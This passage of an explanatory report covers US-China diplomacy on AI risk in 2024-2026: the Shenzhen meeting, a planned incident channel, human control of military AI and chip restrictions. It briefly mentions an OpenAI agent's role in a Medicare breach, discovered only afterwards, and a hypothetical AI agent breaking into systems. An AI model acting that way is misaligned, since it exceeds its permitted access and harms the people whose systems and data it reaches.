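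The United States and China have so far agreed to much less. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the U.S. national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Even so, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency channel revived in the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

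After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces each government's statement. The two are nearly identical, but the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese government calls it AI. The American wording therefore does not mean that the two countries have agreed to discuss limits on superintelligence in the usual sense.

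The channel is meant for accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. He thinks both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The Medicare breach supports his view, since a hotline between Washington and Canberra would not have helped until OpenAI found out what its agent had done.

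A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing declined.

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a modest form of shared safety work that would not require either side to reveal how it builds its models.

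Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. If both countries kept to this, an accidental war would be less likely, but either leader could still order an attack with AI weapons, so the agreement does little about the fear of domination. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

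Neither country has accepted limits on building advanced AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad, and Beijing objected. Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the chip restrictions as one of the main threats to the improvement in relations. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.
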